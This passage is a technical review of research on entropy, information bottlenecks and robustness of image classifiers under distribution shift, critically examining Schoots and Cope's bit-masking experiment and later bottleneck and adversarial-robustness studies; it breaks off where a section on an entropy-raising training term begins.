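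Schoots and Cope then ran the models on five other datasets. The models lost no accuracy on two of them, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Online Products. In a plot of each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the fitted lines for these two datasets coincided with the line of equal accuracy. CIFAR-100 has different categories from CIFAR-10, but the task ignores categories, and the images in both are small everyday photographs. Stanford Online Products contains photographs of goods for sale, which evidently differ from one another in ways that the models could already encode. Schoots and Cope dropped both datasets from the analysis because there was no lost accuracy to recover.

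Accuracy did fall on the other three datasets, least on Plant Village (photographs of plant leaves), more on Colorectal Histology (microscope images of tissue), and most on MNIST (handwritten digits). Some of this loss may have come from the datasets being harder to classify rather than from the shift. Two leaves on plain backgrounds look more alike than a frog and a lorry, so even a model trained on leaves might score lower on them than the CIFAR-10 models score on CIFAR-10. Models trained directly on the three datasets would have shown how much of the loss came from the shift.

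### The three masks

A mask overwrites a chosen share of the bits with 0.5 and leaves the rest as they are. Schoots and Cope applied masks only to finished models, so neither half of a model could adapt to them. They compared three ways of choosing the bits:

- the bits with the lowest entropy
- the bits with the highest entropy
- bits chosen at random

The random mask is the important control. If overwriting random bits also improves accuracy, an improvement from overwriting low-entropy bits doesn't show that low entropy was the problem.

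Schoots and Cope masked between 15% and 50% of the bits, in steps of five percentage points. A 25% mask, for example, overwrites 16 bits of a 64-bit code and 128 bits of a 512-bit code. They limited the main analysis to masks of up to 25% because heavier masking almost always reduced accuracy. They chose this limit after seeing the results, so the averages describe the range in which masking worked best.

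The table gives the mean change in accuracy for all 51 models, in percentage points, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Bits overwritten | CIFAR-10 | Colorectal Histology | MNIST | Plant Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 ± 8.0 | −2.0 ± 14.3 | +9.4 ± 15.6 | +3.0 ± 23.7 |
| Random | +2.5 ± 12.3 | +3.4 ± 10.9 | +4.2 ± 13.7 | +2.1 ± 19.6 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 ± 21.4 | −7.8 ± 19.0 | −16.6 ± 5.3 | −18.5 ± 21.8 |

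Masking the highest-entropy bits hurt performance most on every dataset. The drop on MNIST was large and fairly consistent across models. The remaining bits may still have held enough information, because in the idealised game 48 independent bits would almost always be enough, even if each had fairly low entropy. The trained receivers seem to have depended on particular bits, and they could not make up for the missing ones with the rest.

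The case against low-entropy bits depends mostly on MNIST, where masking them raised accuracy by 5.2 points more than random masking did. On Plant Village the difference was only 0.9 points, far smaller than the standard deviations of around 20. On Colorectal Histology, masking the lowest-entropy bits reduced accuracy while random masking raised it, a 5.4-point difference against the hypothesis. Schoots and Cope are right that removing low-entropy bits can help on unfamiliar data, but their title's claim that low-entropy variables hurt performance on such data holds clearly for only one of the three datasets.

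### Easy and hard versions of the task

The large standard deviations come partly from averaging over very different models. Schoots and Cope therefore also report the results separately for each value of k, this time with about 25% of the bits masked.

| k | Bits overwritten | CIFAR-10 | Colorectal Histology | MNIST | Plant Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest entropy | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +2.8 ± 2.3 | +16.6 ± 7.5 | +8.1 ± 5.5 |
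| 3 | Random | +4.0 ± 1.4 | +5.8 ± 3.0 | +6.5 ± 3.9 | +6.2 ± 2.5 |
| 3 | Highest entropy | +4.0 ± 1.4 | −0.4 ± 4.3 | −12.7 ± 5.2 | −2.9 ± 1.5 |
| 5 | Lowest entropy | +4.5 ± 3.5 | +0.7 ± 7.6 | +22.2 ± 8.0 | +13.8 ± 9.1 |
| 5 | Random | +5.8 ± 3.0 | +5.1 ± 4.9 | +9.5 ± 7.4 | +9.8 ± 4.9 |
| 5 | Highest entropy | +2.7 ± 6.3 | −3.4 ± 8.5 | −12.3 ± 4.6 | −13.3 ± 15.0 |
| 10 | Lowest entropy | +2.2 ± 5.8 | −4.0 ± 12.2 | −3.3 ± 9.2 | −3.0 ± 24.0 |
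| 10 | Random | +3.5 ± 9.1 | +3.9 ± 5.8 | −1.1 ± 5.5 | −3.1 ± 20.7 |
| 10 | Highest entropy | −3.9 ± 19.0 | −4.8 ± 17.3 | −15.4 ± 7.4 | −21.3 ± 26.5 |
| 20 | Lowest entropy | −0.6 ± 5.7 | −7.3 ± 17.5 | +0.7 ± 4.9 | −2.4 ± 17.2 |
| 20 | Random | −0.5 ± 12.0 | −2.6 ± 10.3 | −0.6 ± 6.1 | −0.8 ± 8.2 |
| 20 | Highest entropy | −8.6 ± 20.7 | −13.6 ± 22.2 | −12.9 ± 6.4 | −12.0 ± 12.4 |

With three and five candidates, masking the lowest-entropy bits raised accuracy on MNIST by 16.6 and 22.2 points, more than twice the gain from random masking. It also did somewhat better than random masking on Plant Village. These gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, so they don't seem to be just a general improvement that carried over to the new data. Schoots and Cope's plots of effective robustness are consistent with this, since the lines for the lowest-entropy and random masks lie closer to the line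 of equal accuracy than the line for unmasked models does. On Plant Village, masking recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

With 10 or 20 candidates, the benefit of masking low-entropy bits mostly disappeared. Schoots and Cope could not tell whether this was a real effect of harder tasks or a side effect of the poorer models those tasks produced. The variation in model quality makes the second explanation plausible. But on Colorectal Histology, random masking beat lowest-entropy masking at every value of k, including those with the best models, so poor training does not explain that result.

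The highest-entropy mask's reported average effect on MNIST across all models is a 16.6-point drop in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the separate averages for each k, which are drops of between 12.3 and 15.4 points. The overall average includes lighter masks, but these should do less damage. The mask clearly reduces accuracy on MNIST whichever figure is right.

### Gains on the training distribution

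Light masking of random or low-entropy bits also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself. Schoots and Cope had not expected any mask to help there, because training should already have given the encoder a good code for those images. With three candidates, even masking the highest-entropy bits raised accuracy by 4.0 points, more than masking the lowest-entropy bits did.

They say they have no clear explanation for the gain. They first suspected that the masks were undoing overfitting, but found that accuracy on the test images was about the same as on the training images, or slightly higher.

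The lack of overfitting also weakens the reasoning behind their hypothesis. If a low-entropy bit works like the rare tree in the safari example, it helps with a few memorised training images and fails on new ones. A model that depended on many such bits should do better on its training images than on test images from the same source. Random changes to the images during training may have hidden a small difference between the two, but memorised details seem unlikely to explain gains of 10 or 20 points.

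A simpler possibility is that the codes were too long for receivers trained for only 10 passes through the data. Every extra bit is one more feature that the encoder and receiver may compute differently, and longer codes often gave lower accuracy. If so, overwriting some bits would remove some of the disagreements, whatever the entropy of those bits.

The switch from soft to hard bits could also contribute. If the encoder's output for a bit is close to zero, the channel sends something near 0.5 during training but has to send 0 or 1 at test time. Overwriting the bit with 0.5 would restore a value the receiver had learned to handle. This can only matter if some bits stayed near 0.5 after training, and the switch caused no loss, which suggests that few did.

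### What a value of 0.5 does to different bits

Several features of the design allow explanations that don't involve entropy. Schoots and Cope do not discuss these explanations, and the arguments for them rely on arithmetic and experiments with other models, not on new tests of Schoots and Cope's models.

One problem is the replacement value of 0.5. If a bit is on for half of the images, its average is 0.5, so the replacement removes its information without moving its average. But a bit that is on for 1% of the images has an average of 0.01 and is almost always 0, so replacing it with 0.5 gives the receiver a value that it may hardly ever have received from that bit.

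Suppose that a bit B is on with probability p and that we replace it with a constant c. The mean squared change is

E[(B − c)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − c)².

The first term is the bit's own variation, which the constant removes, and the second comes from shifting the bit's average from p to c. If c is 0.5, the total is always 0.25, because 0 and 1 are both half a unit away. For a bit that is on half the time, all of this is lost variation. For a bit that is on 1% of the time, lost variation contributes 0.0099 and the shift in average contributes 0.2401, or 96% of the total. Masking the highest-entropy bits therefore mostly removes information, while masking nearly constant bits mostly gives the receiver an unusual value.

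Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. They separate the harm done by deleting a component's information from the harm done by a replacement value that passes misleading information to the rest of the network. To keep the second kind small, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences where the task was to identify which of two people was receiving something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing the component with zero, 33% as much as using its average, and 18% as much as using its value from another random input, so most of the apparent damage in the other tests came from the choice of replacement.

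A masked bit could also be set to its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, overwrote half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60% to 51% when they used each neuron's most common value, 50% with its average, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with values taken from random inputs. In an image model, the choice among the first three made no significant difference. Most of the neurons they studied centre on zero, so those three values are often nearly the same, whereas 0.5 is far from both the average and the most common value of a nearly constant bit.

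If an unfamiliar value harms performance, the experiment understates the benefit of removing low-entropy bits, and a better constant would strengthen Schoots and Cope's case. But 0.5 may work well in this task, since it might be neutral for a receiver that scores candidates on how well they match each bit, whatever the bit's usual value. Only a test with other constants could settle this.

Unfamiliar values may also explain why MNIST stands out. A bit for "almost entirely black" would be off for nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs but on for many MNIST digits. The receiver would then repeatedly get an unusual 1 from that bit, and overwriting it with 0.5 would make the input less extreme. In this case, low-entropy bits would be harmful because a rare value had become common, not because the encoder had memorised anything. Counting how often each bit is on for MNIST would test this, but Schoots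 and Cope do not report those counts.

### Redundant bits and the choice of dataset

Schoots and Cope write that the highest-entropy bits necessarily convey the most information. This isn't always true of a group of bits, as the 64 copies of a coin flip show.

Redundancy can also distort the comparison with random masking. Copies of a bit have the same entropy, so they sit together in the ranking. Suppose a 64-bit code contains four copies of each of 16 one-bit features, and the features have different entropies. Masking the 16 lowest-entropy bits removes every copy of four features. A random mask of the same size removes all four copies of any given feature only about 0.3% of the time, so the receiver usually keeps at least one copy of every feature.

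This could explain why random masking did better on Colorectal Histology than either of the other masks. If each bit contributed separately to accuracy, that result would mean that the bits with middling entropy were the harmful ones, which nobody has proposed. If the bits are redundant, the random mask might do less damage because it spreads its losses more evenly. The Colorectal Histology comparison would then be weak evidence about whether low-entropy bits are harmful, and the advantage of the lowest-entropy mask on MNIST would be more impressive, because that mask did better even though its losses were less evenly spread.

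The choice of dataset for ranking the bits also matters, because Schoots and Cope define bit entropy relative to a dataset. They plot the entropies for CIFAR-10 but do not say which dataset they used for the masks. Their hypothesis is about entropy on the training data, so they probably used CIFAR-10. If they instead ranked the bits separately on each new dataset, the lowest-entropy mask would have removed bits that hardly varied among the test images. The result would then show which bits a model can do without once the new data are available, but not that entropy on the training data predicts anything.

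### The significance tests

Schoots and Cope report that paired t-tests found all 12 changes in their main table significant at the 5% level. A paired t-test compares the average difference between matched measurements with its standard error. They do not say what they paired. The obvious choice is each model's accuracy with and without the mask, which gives 51 pairs and a test statistic of

t = mean change / (standard deviation / √51).

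A result is significant if t is above about 2 or below about -2. If the standard deviations in the table describe the changes in individual models, only six of the 12 results are significant: the three on MNIST, the highest-entropy mask on Plant Village, and the random and highest-entropy masks on Colorectal Histology. For the lowest-entropy mask on Plant Village, t is 0.9.

They may have counted each model once for every masking proportion, which would give 153 pairs. Three of the 12 results would still fall short of significance, and the test would overstate the evidence because measurements on the same model are not independent. The effect in the table that is smallest relative to its standard deviation would need more than 300 independent pairs to reach significance. They may instead have paired the data in some other way, or the standard deviations may measure something else.

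Even if all 12 results are significant, they are not enough to support the hypothesis, because each test compares a mask with no mask. Schoots and Cope do not report the test that is needed, which would compare the lowest-entropy mask with the random one in the same models. The difference between those two masks is probably large enough to be significant on MNIST with three or five candidates, but the overall difference of 0.9 points on Plant Village almost certainly is not.

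### Replications and later work

Schoots presented the work in May 2023 at a workshop on domain generalization at ICLR, a machine learning conference. No one appears to have replicated the experiment. Cope's *PhD Research* page, which lists publications up to 2024, and the bibliography *Nandi Schoots*, which runs to August 2025, include no later paper on masking bits by entropy. Both researchers moved on to other subjects, including hidden messages between language models and the training of networks with separable parts.

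Their closest later paper is *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), which grew out of their 2021 work. It studies agents that learn a private code together and then cannot communicate with unfamiliar partners. To make the codes less brittle, Cope and Schoots randomly changed messages during training or shuffled which symbol stood for what. The paper concerns robustness to new partners, whereas in the masking experiment only the images change.

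Other researchers have since found that removing parts of a trained model can help under shift, though they chose the parts differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits, small sets of components sufficient for a task, and drops any component whose place in the circuit changes when the dataset changes slightly. For the class "digital watch", this made the circuit 34% smaller and improved its accuracy by 26%. The dropped neurons responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. These harmful neurons were a separate group from those that rarely fired on the images.

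Among recent work, *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026) has the most similar design. It trains a teacher and a student network to agree through a binary channel of fixed capacity. It reports gains over continuous training methods, including under a change of domain, but the gains under shift come with further training on the new data. Schoots and Cope instead left their models unchanged and studied which bits to ignore. They wrote that an especially important follow-up would be to test whether other systems built on their representations also become more robust without the low-entropy bits, but neither appears to have published such a test.

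## The view that keeping less information makes a model more robust

Schoots and Cope removed bits from trained models. An information bottleneck instead makes a model keep less information from the start. If a network that tells cows from camels stores nothing about the background, a cow on a beach gets the same representation as a cow in a field, so the beach can't cause an error. This view concerns the total entropy H(Z), not the entropies of individual bits.

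Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, put forward a broad version of the view. Neural networks are often overconfident, can memorise random labels, and make mistakes on slightly altered images. Fischer's hypothesis was that these faults share a cause, which is that models retain too much information about their training data. The ideal representation would satisfy

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y),

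so that Z holds everything the input reveals about the label and nothing else.

Part of the case is statistical. Fischer cites a bound on the gap between the information measured on N training examples and its true value. The bound grows in proportion to 2^I/√N, where I is the measured I(X;Z), so each extra bit doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. But the bound applies to new data from the training distribution. For distribution shift, supporters of the view also have to explain why penalizing the amount of information would remove the right information, since one bit can record either whether the animal is a cow or whether the background is green.

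### A two-feature example

Ahuja and colleagues base their explanation on an example with two binary features. The invariant feature X_inv is the animal's shape, 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the two are equally common. The label always equals X_inv. The spurious feature X_spu is the background, 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and it equals X_inv with probability p. Suppose p is 0.9.

A linear classifier answers "cow" if

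w_inv X_inv + w_spu X_spu > ½(w_inv + w_spu).

Any weights with w_inv > |w_spu| give zero training error, even on the cows that stand on sand, so training accuracy is no reason to prefer a classifier that ignores the background. For example, if w_inv is 1 and w_spu is 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. A camel on ordinary grass scores 0.5 and is classified correctly. But if a new photograph has grass twice as green as any in training, so that X_spu is 2, the camel scores 1 and the classifier labels it a cow.

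Entropy does distinguish between the options:

| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest possible training error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Invariant only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 10% |

The extra 0.47 bits in the first row record whether the background disagrees with the shape, which happens 10% of the time. If training picks the lowest-entropy representation among those with zero error, it picks the invariant feature alone.

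Both features have one bit of entropy, so the background is rejected only because it predicts the wrong label for 10% of the training images. If every training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, both features would have zero error, and the entropy penalty would not favor either one.

The layer at which one measures the entropy also matters. If the classifier uses the background, the score on the left-hand side of the inequality takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. If it doesn't, the score takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The final answer, cow or camel, has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, so an entropy penalty on a layer that holds only the answer would be the same for both classifiers.

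Ordinary training also moves towards the right classifier in this example, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the penalty speeds this up. By the time training with the penalty has reduced w_spu to 0.1% of w_inv, w_spu is still at least 9% of w_inv under ordinary training.

### When the penalty provably works

Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to linear classification with any number of features, under these assumptions:

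- The label depends only on the invariant features Z_inv, through a linear boundary. Noise flips it with the same probability q, below ½, in every environment.
- The input is an invertible linear mixture of Z_inv and the spurious features Z_spu.
- In training, the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary.
- Every value that the invariant features take in a new environment also occurs in some training environment.
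- In training, Z_spu = A Z_inv + W, where A is a matrix and W is bounded, continuous noise with a mean of zero.

Under these assumptions, among the classifiers with a training error of at most q, the one with the lowest output entropy has an error of q in every new environment, which is the best possible. This holds even if the spurious features take values they never took in training. Ordinary training fails under the same assumptions, and so does invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

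The penalty works because of the noise W. Any linear classifier's score can be written as c·Z_inv + v·W, where v contains its weights on the spurious features. If the score has the right sign for every value of W, so does its average over W, which is c·Z_inv because W has a mean of zero. The classifier can therefore drop the noise without losing accuracy. This lowers the entropy of its score, because adding independent noise to a variable raises the variable's entropy. The classifier with the lowest entropy must therefore have v = 0.

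The first assumption fails if the spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant ones lack. Suppose a quarter of the labels in a set of handwritten digits are wrong, and each digit's colour is chosen according to its label, even when the label is wrong. Colour can then predict the labels better than shape does, so training for low error favours keeping it. For linear regression, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the entropy penalty fails in such cases, while an invariance constraint succeeds if there are enough sufficiently varied training environments. In one of their classification examples, the penalty excludes the invariant features because they take more bits than the spurious one.

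They expect most datasets with human labels to meet the first assumption, since people label a picture by the animal, not the grass. But developers usually can't check this, so they recommend combining the penalty with the invariance constraint, which succeeds in both settings.

### Tests with shifted colours and backgrounds

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four combinations on image datasets. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test data, in per cent.

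| Dataset | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Invariance constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shifted MNIST | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured MNIST with noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In colour-shifted MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in nearly all training images, but the test colours are random. The penalty raised accuracy by 11.5 points. A model trained on digits with uninformative colours reached 99%, so the penalty closed less than a third of the gap.

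The noisy-label version has only two classes, and the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. As the theory predicts, the penalty alone was not enough there. It scored 50.2%, about what guessing would give. The invariance constraint worked much better, but only when the researchers tuned the methods on examples from the test distribution. When they tuned on the training environments instead, all four methods scored below 20%.

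Terra Incognita consists of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test images come from a location that does not appear in training. The gain of 6.6 points is suggestive at best, because it rests on three runs per method with standard deviations of 4.4 and 2.1. The COCO test images show everyday objects against background colours not used in training. The result there is clearer, because the gain of 9 points is several times the variation between runs.

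The penalty had its largest effect on a synthetic version of the cow and camel task. It reduced the error from 42% to zero with three training environments, and from 37% to 2% with six. But with six environments, combining the penalty with the constraint gave an error of 43%. The theorem covers this combination too, but it describes the best solution and does not guarantee that training will find it.

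All of these tests used the variance of a layer in place of its entropy. In the two-feature example this makes no difference to the result. Suppose that the score of the hardest training example has to be at least ½ away from the threshold, and write s for |w_spu|, so that w_inv is at least 1 + s. At the smallest permitted w_inv, the variance of the score is

¼ [1 + 2(1 ± 0.8) s(1 + s)],

with a plus sign if w_spu is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. Either way, it is smallest at s = 0, where the classifier ignores the background. In a larger network the two measures can disagree, so the tests are good evidence that reducing the spread of a representation can help, and weaker evidence about its entropy.

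### When the spurious feature is the simpler one

The theorem's last assumption is that the spurious features are noisier than they need to be to predict the label. The opposite seems more likely in many photographs, where cows appear in many poses and sizes against a plain green field.

In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng and Jia (2022) showed that the entropy penalty can select the wrong feature. In one of their examples, the invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign gives the label. Its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The spurious feature takes two values in each training environment, one per class, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each feature alone gives zero training error, and the penalty selects the spurious one because it has lower entropy. In the test environment, the spurious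 feature's sign reverses, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

They prove that this happens more generally if the spurious features separate the training classes with a linear boundary and have lower entropy than the invariant features. If the data have many spurious dimensions and come from few environments, some combination of those dimensions will probably meet the first condition by chance.

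Their experiments on synthetic data fit this analysis. When the spurious features had the higher entropy, the penalty reduced the error from 45–50% to about 22%, although it helped less when a random rotation mixed the features. When the spurious features had the lower entropy, the penalty made the error worse. On one dataset, ordinary training had an error of 16–18% because the invariant features separated the classes by a wide margin, and the penalty raised it to 50%, no better than guessing.

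Deng and Jia proposed to correct such mistakes with extra supervision. Their method uses the entropy penalty to find candidate features, then changes those features in a training example and asks a person to label the result. If the label stays the same, the features must be spurious, so the method discards them and starts again. On the dataset where the penalty had done harm, the method's average error was between 1% and 11%. They also showed that training need not cover every value of the invariant features, as long as every linear classifier that is optimal on those features in training remains optimal in the new environments.

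The counterexample depends on a linear encoder, which cannot merge the values 2, 3 and 4 into one. A deep network can merge them, and would then need only one bit for the invariant feature too. The penalty would then be the same for both features, instead of favouring the wrong one.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) instead penalised H(Z|Y), the entropy of the representation within each class. Its proof assumes that the representation is a weighted sum of an invariant feature and a spurious feature, which are independent given the label. If the invariant feature has lower within-class entropy than the spurious one, the sum's within-class entropy is lowest when the spurious feature has zero weight. On colour-shifted MNIST, combining this penalty with an invariance constraint scored 85.7%, compared with 71.8% for the earlier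 methods. With noisy labels, it scored 17.5%, about the same as ordinary training.

This is the strongest result for an entropy penalty on colour-shifted MNIST, but the proof may not explain it. In training, each digit almost always has the same colour, while its handwritten shape varies widely. The raw data therefore seem to violate the assumption that shape varies less than colour within each class. The assumption could still hold for the features a network learns, if the network has already mapped the many forms of a digit to similar values.

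### Matching representations across domains

The results so far assume a particular relation between the spurious and invariant features. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) asked more generally which representations guarantee that a classifier trained in one domain, such as photographs, will work in another, such as sketches. They assume unlimited training data from the first domain and, among the classifiers that are optimal there, consider the one that performs worst in the second. They also assume that the best prediction for any input is the same in every domain, and that the same set of best predictions occurs in every domain. For ordinary classification, the last condition means that every class occurs in every domain.

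Their theorem gives two conditions, which are necessary as well as sufficient. A representation is optimal exactly when

1. it allows the best possible prediction of the label in all domains at once, and
2. it takes the same set of values in every domain.

The second condition matters because training on photographs does not constrain what a classifier does with values of Z that photographs never produce. If sketches produce such values, a classifier that is perfect on photographs can give any answer for sketches. The frequencies of the values may differ between domains, as long as each value occurs in every domain.

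Minimising H(Z) enforces the second condition. Among encoders that keep everything needed to predict the label, one with the lowest possible entropy must give the same value of Z to all inputs with the same best prediction, because separate values would add entropy without improving any prediction. Since every domain contains the full range of best predictions, every domain produces every value of Z.

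This is more than the theorem requires. Write D for the domain an input comes from. For a deterministic encoder,

H(Z) = I(Z;D) + H(Z|D).

The first term is information about the domain, and the second is variation within domains. To see the difference, suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, that half of the images are photographs and half are sketches, and that half of the animals in each group face left. Three encoders that all keep the class compare as follows:

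| What Z records | H(Z) | I(Z;D) | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and domain | 2 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Class only | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| Class and direction | 2 bits | 0 bits | Yes |

The first and third encoders have the same entropy. A classifier trained on photographs can fail completely on sketches with the first encoder, but with the third, every value of Z appears in training, so the classifier will label every sketch correctly. An entropy penalty would remove the direction as well as the domain, although the direction does no harm when training data are unlimited. Ruan and colleagues therefore also designed a penalty on I(Z;D) alone. Unlike the entropy penalty, however, it requires a domain label for each training image.

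A test on PACS, an image dataset with four domains, approximated the worst case by adding wrongly labelled images from the target domain to the classifier's training data. Both bottleneck penalties raised performance in the target domain nearly to the level in the source domain. In a more ordinary test, they raised accuracy from 95.9% to 96.7%.

The encoder in the worst-case test had seen labelled images from all four domains. When the researchers withheld the target domain from the encoder and used the domain penalty, the average log-likelihood of the correct labels fell from −0.8 to −4.2, where 0 would be perfect. This is consistent with another theorem they proved, that no method can reliably do better than a constant representation without some knowledge of the target domain.

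### An entropy penalty on CLIP

Captions can supply some of that knowledge. A photograph and a sketch of a dog are likely to have similar captions, so a representation that keeps little beyond what an image shares with its caption should drop most of the difference in style. Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on captions is why it is more robust than models that learn only from altered copies of images.

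CLIP's own training had no entropy penalty. They could not repeat it with one, so they froze a large CLIP model, added a small network on top, and trained that network on 400 million captioned images. The penalty came from data compression. A second model, q, learns to estimate how probable each value of Z is, and

H(Z) ≤ E[−log₂ q(Z)],

where the right-hand side is the average number of bits it would take to store Z with a code based on q. This is a direct bound on the entropy of rounded values, so it is closer to the quantity in the theory than variance is. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet then used the resulting representation.

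| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average on seven shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 75.2% | 52.6% |
| Further training, no penalty | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| Further training with entropy penalty | 74.2% | 51.3% |

The penalty improved accuracy on all seven shifted datasets. As expected from the argument about captions, the gains were largest on artistic renditions (2.7 points) and sketches (1.9 points), where style changes most. ImageNet accuracy also rose by 0.4 points, so part of the average gain of 1.3 points may reflect a better classifier overall.

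Still, further training made the model worse, and the penalty recovered only half of the decline. Ruan and colleagues attribute the decline to lower-quality data and to training only the added network, and they expect larger gains from a model trained with the penalty throughout. The experiment can't confirm that, and although it shows that the penalty made this further training less harmful, it doesn't show that the penalty made CLIP more robust.

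The kind of training data seems to have mattered more than the penalty. On PACS, a small CLIP model reached 90.3% without adjustment, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary baseline. Adding a trained network on top raised this to 91.2%, and adding the domain penalty raised it to 92.0%. DINO, a model that learned from altered copies of images without captions, reached 76.1% with the same penalty.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck and adversarial attacks

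The largest claims for bottlenecks concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly in order to cause an error. An attack can be seen as a worst-case distribution shift. Fischer had proposed to penalise

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z),

which is the information about the input that Z still holds once the label is known. This conditional entropy bottleneck makes the same trade-off as the original bottleneck with different weights, but it has a clear target, because the penalty is zero when Z holds nothing beyond the label. For a deterministic encoder, it equals the within-class entropy H(Z|Y).

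Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, implemented the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) by adding random noise to a late layer and penalising the squared distance between each representation and a learned average for its class. This penalty pushes the layer towards neural collapse. On CIFAR-10, their models were about 94% to 95% accurate on normal images. Under one type of attack they scored over 80%, compared with 66% for a similar network without a bottleneck. Under another type, the network without a bottleneck scored 8%, while many of their models beat a network trained on that type of attack. Stronger bottlenecks generally made the models more robust, until the bottlenecks were so strong that the networks failed to learn.

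Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that such results had overestimated the models' robustness. The attacks search for a harmful change to the input by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. In the bottleneck models, the gradient was often unreliable, so the search failed even though harmful changes existed.

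One warning sign came from tests on handwritten digits, where some bottleneck models scored above 10% against an attack that could change each pixel by up to half of its range. Such an attack can turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than 10%. When the researchers repeated a different attack from many random starting points, they could drive accuracy to zero.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks. Networks without a bottleneck scored zero, while the scores of bottleneck models varied widely between training runs, with a best of 15.8%. Some bottleneck models did significantly better than the undefended networks, but the researchers considered the evidence across both datasets inconclusive, though they did establish that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence.

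They also tried a toy problem much like the cow and camel example. The sign of one feature always gives the label, and the sign of a second feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The first feature ranges from −10 to 10 and the second only from −1 to 1, so the first feature's sign is also harder for an attacker to reverse. In theory, an ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first feature. But the classifier they trained with a bottleneck also used the second feature, and an attacker could exploit this by shifting that feature by 1. They could not say whether the training process, the approximations in the penalty or something else was responsible.

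The reassessment did not cover ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, where Fischer and Alemi had also reported gains. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a model with a strong bottleneck had an error index of 52.0, compared with 61.2 for a model with a weak one. However, the training images for both models had included changes in brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions in the test.

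A later comparison found much less benefit from the older variational bottleneck, which penalises a bound on I(X;Z). In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues found that the bottleneck reduced the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.0% to 15.2%, but raised it from 41.3% to 42.2% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. They argue that a robust representation should keep every signal related to the label, because a corruption may destroy the few signals that a compressed representation relies on.

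## The view that keeping more information makes a model more robust

A network that keeps only the information its training task requires may lack information it needs after a shift. Suppose a model tells cows from camels by their outlines and stores nothing else. If fog blurs the outlines in new photographs, coat colour might still identify the animal, but the model has discarded the colour. The outlines also won't help if someone later wants to sort the cows by breed. On this view, an encoder should keep more than the training task requires, because nobody knows in advance which details will be useful after a shift.

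Ordinary training discards usable information. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared how well different features could be read from a network before and after training. Training made task-relevant features easier to read, but it suppressed irrelevant features and even some relevant ones. When a model learned to predict both an easy feature and a hard one, its representation closely resembled that of a model trained on the easy feature alone.

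Harun and colleagues tested this view most directly. They raised an encoder's entropy during training to counteract neural collapse, then reused the encoder on other datasets.

### Neural collapse and differential entropy

As a classifier trains, its late-layer representations of each class gather around that class's average. The averages move as far apart as possible, until every pair is equally distant, so the averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle. The network then effectively assigns each input to the nearest average.

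A fully collapsed layer is close to the ideal of the information bottleneck. With 100 equally common classes, the layer takes 100 values and has a Shannon entropy of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, all of which describe the class. Two images of the same class have the same representation, so no later classifier can tell them apart.

Harun and colleagues measure collapse by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them:

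NC1 = (1/C) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

Collapse has a much larger effect on differential entropy than on Shannon entropy. With Y for the class,

h(Z) = h(Z|Y) + I(Z;Y) ≤ h(Z|Y) + log₂ C.

If every class shrinks to half its width in a layer with 512 dimensions, h(Z|Y) falls by 512 bits. The entropy of the class label limits the gap between h(Z) and h(Z|Y) to 6.6 bits, so h(Z) also falls without limit as the classes shrink towards points. But h(Z) can fall to minus infinity while the classes stay widely spread, if one unit becomes an exact copy of another.

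### A training term that raises entropy

Harun and colleagues add a nearest-neighbour term to the classification loss:

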